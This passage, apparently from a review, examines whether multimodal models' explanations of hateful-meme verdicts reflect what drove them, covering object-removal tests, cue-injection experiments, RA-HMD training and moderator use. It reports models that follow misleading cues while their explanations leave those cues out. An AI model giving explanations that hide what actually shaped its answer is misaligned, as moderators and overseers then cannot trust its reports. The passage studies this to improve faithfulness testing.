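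When the model gives its verdict before its explanation, the flip rate is zero by design, but the explanation may still name features that influenced the verdict. Menzat and colleagues built a test for whether it does.

They used an image editor to remove one object from a picture and compared the model's answer probabilities before and after, p and p′:

TVD = ½ · Σ_k |p_k − p′_k|

Total variation distance (TVD) ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If moving the car into a single bay lowered the probability of "hateful" from 80% to 30%, TVD would be ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Menzat and colleagues then checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the removed object. Their score is the correlation between TVD and mentions, so it is high when explanations mention objects that affect the answer and leave out those that don't.

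They tested eight open models on two datasets, one of questions about pictures and one on whether a picture supports a statement. Explanations written after the answer scored higher for every model on both datasets, averaging 0.303 against 0.200 on the first and 0.264 against 0.129 on the second.

This result is surprising if a faithful explanation has to come before the answer, but part of it may be due to noise. As a control, Menzat and colleagues had the editor reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. For the one model they tested, the average TVD was 0.035 when the answer came first and 0.079 when the explanation did. Answers given after an explanation therefore varied more for reasons unrelated to the object, which would weaken the correlation. Even the higher scores are modest, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

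For memes, the benign confounders in Hateful Memes could be used instead of edited pictures. If replacing the picture changes MemeIntel's verdict, its explanation should mention something in the picture.

Another option is to add a cue, but a model can mention a cue and still follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 images of coloured polygons that it had described correctly without cues. When they marked a wrong answer on the image, the model chose that answer 44 times and did not mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When they added a text hint for the same wrong answer, it followed the cues 49 times but mentioned neither in only six of those cases. The model mentioned the cues more often but also made more errors, and in 35 of the 49 errors it mentioned the text but not the marks.

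Newer commercial models varied widely by task in how often they followed misleading cues. One model, which the researchers accessed as "gpt-6-luna", followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. It followed none in 48 attempts on the recoloured photographs.

When the model writes **the explanation first**, the verdict can depend on it but doesn't have to, because the verdict may be fixed before the writing starts. Researchers could cut the explanation off after each sentence and record the probability of "hateful". If the probability is 95% before the first sentence and stays there, the explanation probably made little difference. If it jumps when the explanation identifies the sarcasm, that sentence may matter, and researchers could then corrupt it to check. MemeReason needs this test on its private trace, because its public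 explanation comes after the label.

### Accurate classifiers with poor explanations

Training can improve classification without improving explanations. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RA-HMD, a method that trains a multimodal model on labels without rationales. In the first stage, the model learns to output "benign" or "hateful", while a small separate classifier learns the same labels from the model's internal representation.

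One alternative to RA-HMD classified memes directly from the internal representation of Qwen2-VL-7B's last token, without the separate layers that RA-HMD adds. Accuracy on Hateful Memes reached about 77%, but the model could no longer write coherent text, so it could classify memes without being able to explain its verdicts.

Ordinary fine-tuning on labels did less damage. The model reached 78.6% accuracy, against 82.1% for the full RA-HMD system, and could still generate explanations when prompted. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare these explanations with those from RA-HMD's first stage, using HatReD's human-written reasons as the standard. It rated RA-HMD's explanations better in 61.5% of comparisons, tied in 13.8% and worse in 24.7%. The average scores were 7.5 for RA-HMD and 6.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

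The comparison partly measures accuracy. The prompt told the judge that each meme was hateful, so an explanation that called it harmless was at a disadvantage. In all three published examples, RA-HMD's model answers "yes" and the other model answers "no". The comparison also left out the original Qwen model, so the scores can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning made its explanations worse or failed to improve them. Mei and colleagues suspect overfitting. The ordinary fine-tuned model did lose about one point on each of three general image-understanding benchmarks, while RA-HMD's scores barely changed.

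Even the better explanations were sometimes poor. One example meme refers to the September 11 attacks in a political context. RA-HMD's model correctly classifies it as hateful, but its explanation faults the meme for suggesting that the Twin Towers "should be voted into the government", which seems to misread the joke. The other explanations mostly name the targeted group and repeat that the meme is offensive, so a moderator would learn little from them beyond the verdict.

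### What an after-the-fact explanation can still offer

Even if an explanation didn't cause the classifier's verdict, it can help a moderator decide whether a meme breaks the rules. It can identify the group under attack, a person in the picture or a historical event behind the caption, and the moderator can check each of these. For example, if a rationale includes a reference to Anne Frank that the moderator had missed, the moderator can look it up. Whether the meme refers to her doesn't depend on how the classifier reached its verdict.

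For this use, it helps to separate the claims a person can check from the judgment they support. In the parking rationale, anyone can see whether the car is parked across two bays and whether the caption mentions a wife, and can easily confirm that the stereotype about women drivers exists. The moderator then decides whether the meme uses that stereotype to mock women.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, automate part of such a check. They split a model's reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions, and use other models to check each description against the image. Accuracy alone would miss false descriptions, because a correct answer can follow from one. Having the model rewrite the descriptions that failed the check reduced the share of unsupported descriptions without lowering accuracy.

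The defence has limits. An explanation can be accurate about every detail and still mislead by leaving out the evidence for the other side. And when a user appeals and asks why the system flagged a post, the platform needs a faithful explanation of the verdict, not just a true account of the meme.

Removing the verdict from the explanation may not solve the first problem. Wang and colleagues' context prompt did not mention hatefulness, yet the context GPT-3 wrote in response lowered the average rating of non-hateful tweets from 3.16 to 2.82. It also led some readers to label hateful tweets as non-hateful. Readers rated the informativeness of the context for hateful tweets at 1.95 out of 5, because GPT-3 often just summarized the tweet. A current model that can process the image and search for references should do better. A trial with working moderators could compare that model's factual notes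 with one-sided and two-sided explanations, including on memes whose official labels are wrong.
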